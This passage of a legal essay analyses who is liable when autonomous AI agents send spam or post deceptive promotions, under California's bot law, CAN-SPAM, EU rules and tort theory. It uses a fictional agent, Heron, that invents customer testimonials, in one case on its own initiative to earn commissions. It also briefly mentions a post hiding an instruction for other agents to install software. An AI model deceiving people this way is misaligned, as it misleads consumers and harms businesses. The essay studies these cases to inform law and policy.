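California's bot law (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*) prohibits using a bot to mislead someone only when the person using it intends to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the message's content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote. A person who discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

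The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) points out that the law's definition of a bot covers only accounts where "all or substantially all" of the posts aren't the result of a person. An operator who dictates every post could argue that the account isn't a bot. The law puts no new duties on platforms.

California's chatbot disclosure law doesn't state a penalty. In *California's New Chatbot Disclosure Law*, the firm Gordon Law expects the rules on misleading advertising to apply, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation and up to six months in jail. The firm gives $25,000 as the fine for deceiving 100 customers, but 100 fines of $2,500 would total $250,000.

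The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows unsolicited commercial email, to businesses as well as individuals, but sets conditions. The email needs an honest sender and subject line, a notice that it is an advertisement, a postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days. (EU law is stricter and generally requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual.)

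An iLands agent's offer of a $20 report looks commercial, so under the Act it would need an opt-out in the first email. PawLogic added its unsubscribe link only after complaints. A request for a donation is less clearly commercial, and the thank-you notes from AI Village probably weren't commercial.

It is also unclear who counts as the sender when an agent sends an email that no person told it to send. The Act covers anyone who pays or induces "another person" to send one, but an agent isn't a person, and giving it a balance that runs out may not count as inducing it to send email. A court might avoid the problem by treating the agent as the operator's or the platform's equipment.

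### Three posts by Heron

Heron, the fictional agent from earlier, posts this on a forum for people: "Lost my files this morning. SafeCopy had them back in four seconds. Best $5 I spend." Its operator makes SafeCopy and told Heron to pose as a happy customer.

Consumer law clearly covers this case. The operator posed as a consumer, which the EU directive bans outright, and created a testimonial from a customer who doesn't exist, which the FTC's rule bans. Whether the bot law applies is less certain, because the operator ordered the post. Closer direction by an operator makes intent easier to prove but makes it harder to show that the account is a bot.

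Adding "I'm an AI" would provide a defence under the bot law and satisfy the text of Article 50, but it would not reveal that the operator owns SafeCopy, and the story would still be false.

Now suppose the operator's only instruction to Heron was to earn money. Heron finds a backup company that pays $2 for each new customer, signs up and posts the same invented story about that company's product. The operator learns of the post a week later.

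The bot law hardly applies, because the operator didn't intend to mislead anyone and the agent has no intent that the law recognises. The EU directive doesn't require intent, so an operator running the agent as a business would probably be liable. If this was a hobbyist's first commission, a court would have to decide whether one sale makes someone a trader. In the United States, the post is probably deceptive regardless of what the operator knew, but a penalty under the review rule depends on knowledge. An operator who reads a complaint and leaves the post up has a much weaker defence. The backup company also has some responsibility, because the FTC expects advertisers to instruct and monitor the people who promote their products.

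In the last case, Heron praises SafeCopy on a forum where only agents can post. All the consumer laws above protect people, and the guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems from Article 50 if the output isn't meant to reach people. That exclusion is harder to apply to a forum like Moltbook, which people read. But they can't reply there, and the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange, so Article 50(1) may not apply even to posts that thousands of people see.

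The law could still apply when an agent relies on Heron's post and spends its user's money. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. To prove unfairness, it would have to show that the practice caused consumers substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. It wouldn't have to show that a person read the post. If the post contained a hidden instruction to install SafeCopy, laws against computer misuse might fit better than advertising law. The law is least settled in this third case, which will matter more as agents do more of people's shopping.

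### Who should pay for the harm

Fines don't normally compensate the person who lost money. To get compensation, the victim usually needs a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that courts have looked at how much control the user had and how far the developer could foresee the harm. Both tests are harder to apply to agents, since the operator may not control a particular post and the developer may not foresee it.

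Holding the operator liable is simple. The operator chose to run the agent, can switch it off and usually keeps what it earns. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which calls this sponsor liability, objects that operators would control their agents tightly, which would limit what agents can do. For agents that write to strangers, tighter control might be an improvement. A more serious problem is that an operator may be anonymous or have no money, in which case the victim gets nothing.

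Developers are easier to find, and they can prevent the same harm in thousands of agents by changing a model. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer whose design hides an agent's helpers from the user can't blame the user for failing to stop them. It accepts that a user's malicious prompt may break the link between the developer's design and the harm, although a developer who made misuse easy might still have some liability. But developers usually can't tell whether an agent is praising its own operator's product, so they would struggle to prevent hidden advertising.

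*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two kinds of legal claim against developers: product liability for defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits made unfairly at others' expense. Unjust enrichment could work against a company that earns a commission on every sale its agents make. It would be much less effective against spam, because the developer may earn almost nothing from each email.

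Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that it may be the only stable way to assign liability for harm from advanced AI. Strict liability helps victims who can't get the logs they would need to prove carelessness. According to the paper, though, it works best when an AI functions as a limited tool with a defect, and an agent that plans its own sales campaign doesn't fit that description. If strict liability made developers or forums pay for every false post, they would have good reason to block honest recommendations too.

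The EU has chosen a limited form of strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, property damage and loss of personal data such as family photos. If SafeCopy wiped someone's photos, they might have a claim against its maker, but someone who merely wasted $5 because of Heron's post would not. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

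*The Agent Economy* recommends sharing liability over time, with operators liable at first and agents later carrying insurance or putting up crypto tokens as collateral. An insurer would pay the victim and recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims would be paid quickly, but somebody would still have to work out each party's share of the liability, which could cost far more than a $25 loss. Insurers would also struggle to price policies without a record of past claims.

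Liability for promotion should probably start with the operator and any advertiser who pays for the posts, because they know about the payment. A host that controls the agent's email should be liable for missing opt-outs. Holding the developer liable makes more sense when the harm comes from something the model does for many unrelated operators.

### Harm from many separate agents

Suppose 300 agents, each with a different operator, post the false claim that a program called SafeCopy deletes files, and its maker loses $60,000 in sales. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's act. The maker would have lost almost as much if any one of the posts had been missing, so every operator can argue that their agent made no difference.

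Courts can hold people jointly liable if they acted together, but these operators never agreed on anything. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug sue several manufacturers, although she couldn't identify the one that had made the pills. Each could be liable in proportion to its market share. A court could similarly divide SafeCopy's loss, at $200 per post. But the manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, while one of these posts may have had 10,000 readers and another none.

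Who should pay also depends on how the agents came to make the claim. If one model invented it 300 times, the developer is the obvious defendant. If 299 agents copied it from the first, that agent's operator may be. To find out, SafeCopy's maker would need logs of what each agent had read before it posted, but 300 different people may hold those logs or have deleted them. *Acting with AI* argues that missing evidence isn't neutral when the developer or operator controlled the logging. A court could therefore draw conclusions against a party that kept no records. Even so, pursuing 300 anonymous people for $200 each would cost more than it recovered.

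### Two early decisions

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to Jake Moffatt, a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that operators may struggle to avoid liability by blaming their agents. However, responsibility was easy to assign in this case because everyone knew the chatbot was Air Canada's.

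In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of offering a service that could produce detailed fake reviews from very little input, and obtained an order banning the service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside and said that the complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law. The reversal suggests that the FTC, at least for now, is less willing to hold toolmakers liable for what their customers might do. The decision didn't change the duties of businesses that post fake reviews.

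Neither case involved an agent with its own social media account. *Agents of Chaos* notes that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents. EU authorities can apply more specific rules, but the disclosure duty took effect only in August 2026.

### Rules written for agents

Lawmakers have been slow to update the older laws. A California bill, AB 410, would have added generative AI to the bot law's definitions. The version in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 410* (2025) still required an intent to mislead, so it might not have covered a promotion that an agent came up with itself. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), a committee held the bill on 29 August 2025. In the EU, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026), Commissioner Michael McGrath promised to propose a Digital Fairness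 Act by the end of 2026. The act would strengthen consumer protection online. Rules on influencers are under discussion, and agents that earn commissions would raise many of the same problems as influencers.

Other proposals are specific to agents. Shambaugh has called for operators to be traceable, and the EU guidelines partly support this. They suggest that digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and of what it may do for its client, but do not require it. Such proof would help a victim find the right person, although a deceptive operator could use someone else's identity.

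A public register would go further, but it would have to define what counts as one agent. *Operational Agency* describes tools in which a single instruction starts a team of agents, and cites a warning from Chan and colleagues that nobody has a reliable way to tell when one agent has created another. Registering operators would be simpler, but even a $50 annual fee would burden hobbyists, since the average iLands agent uses only about $84 of computation a year.

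California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it covers catastrophic risks and physical harm, so a flood of unwanted emails wouldn't count. A rule for agents could require a company to warn the owner of any site its agents had disrupted. OpenAI could have messaged the German wiki's administrator with almost no effort. A hobbyist might not know that their agent had disrupted a site, so a fairer deadline for them would start when someone complains.

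Open-source projects have the most trouble complying with all of these rules. OpenClaw's maintainers can't register people they have never met, and if they built an identity check into the software, anyone could remove it from their own copy. Lawmakers could instead put the duty on services that agents rely on, such as email and payment providers, and apply it only to agents that sell things or write to many strangers. An agent sending 200 sales pitches a day would then need a traceable operator, but a hobbyist's calendar assistant wouldn't need to be registered.
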